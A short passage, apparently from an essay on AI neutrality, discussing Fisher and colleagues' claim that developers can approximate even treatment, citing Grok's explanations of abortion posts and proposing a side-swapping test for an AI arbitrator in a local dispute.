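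Fisher and colleagues reply that developers can still approximate neutrality. A possible example from the trials is Grok, whose explanations of abortion posts were closer to even treatment without the guideline about mainstream narratives than with it. That comparison requires a standard of even treatment, but not a definition of perfect neutrality. The standard here was that Grok should support posts from both sides equally often. Someone who believes that one side's posts contain more errors would reject that standard, and more data about Grok could not settle the disagreement.

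The parties to a single dispute can at least agree on how to judge an AI arbitrator before they know its verdict. For example, the parents and shopkeepers of Mill Lane could ask it to decide several invented disputes about closing the road, then swap which side wants the closure and ask again. If it consistently favoured the shopkeepers whichever position they took, the parents could refuse to use it before it heard the real case.
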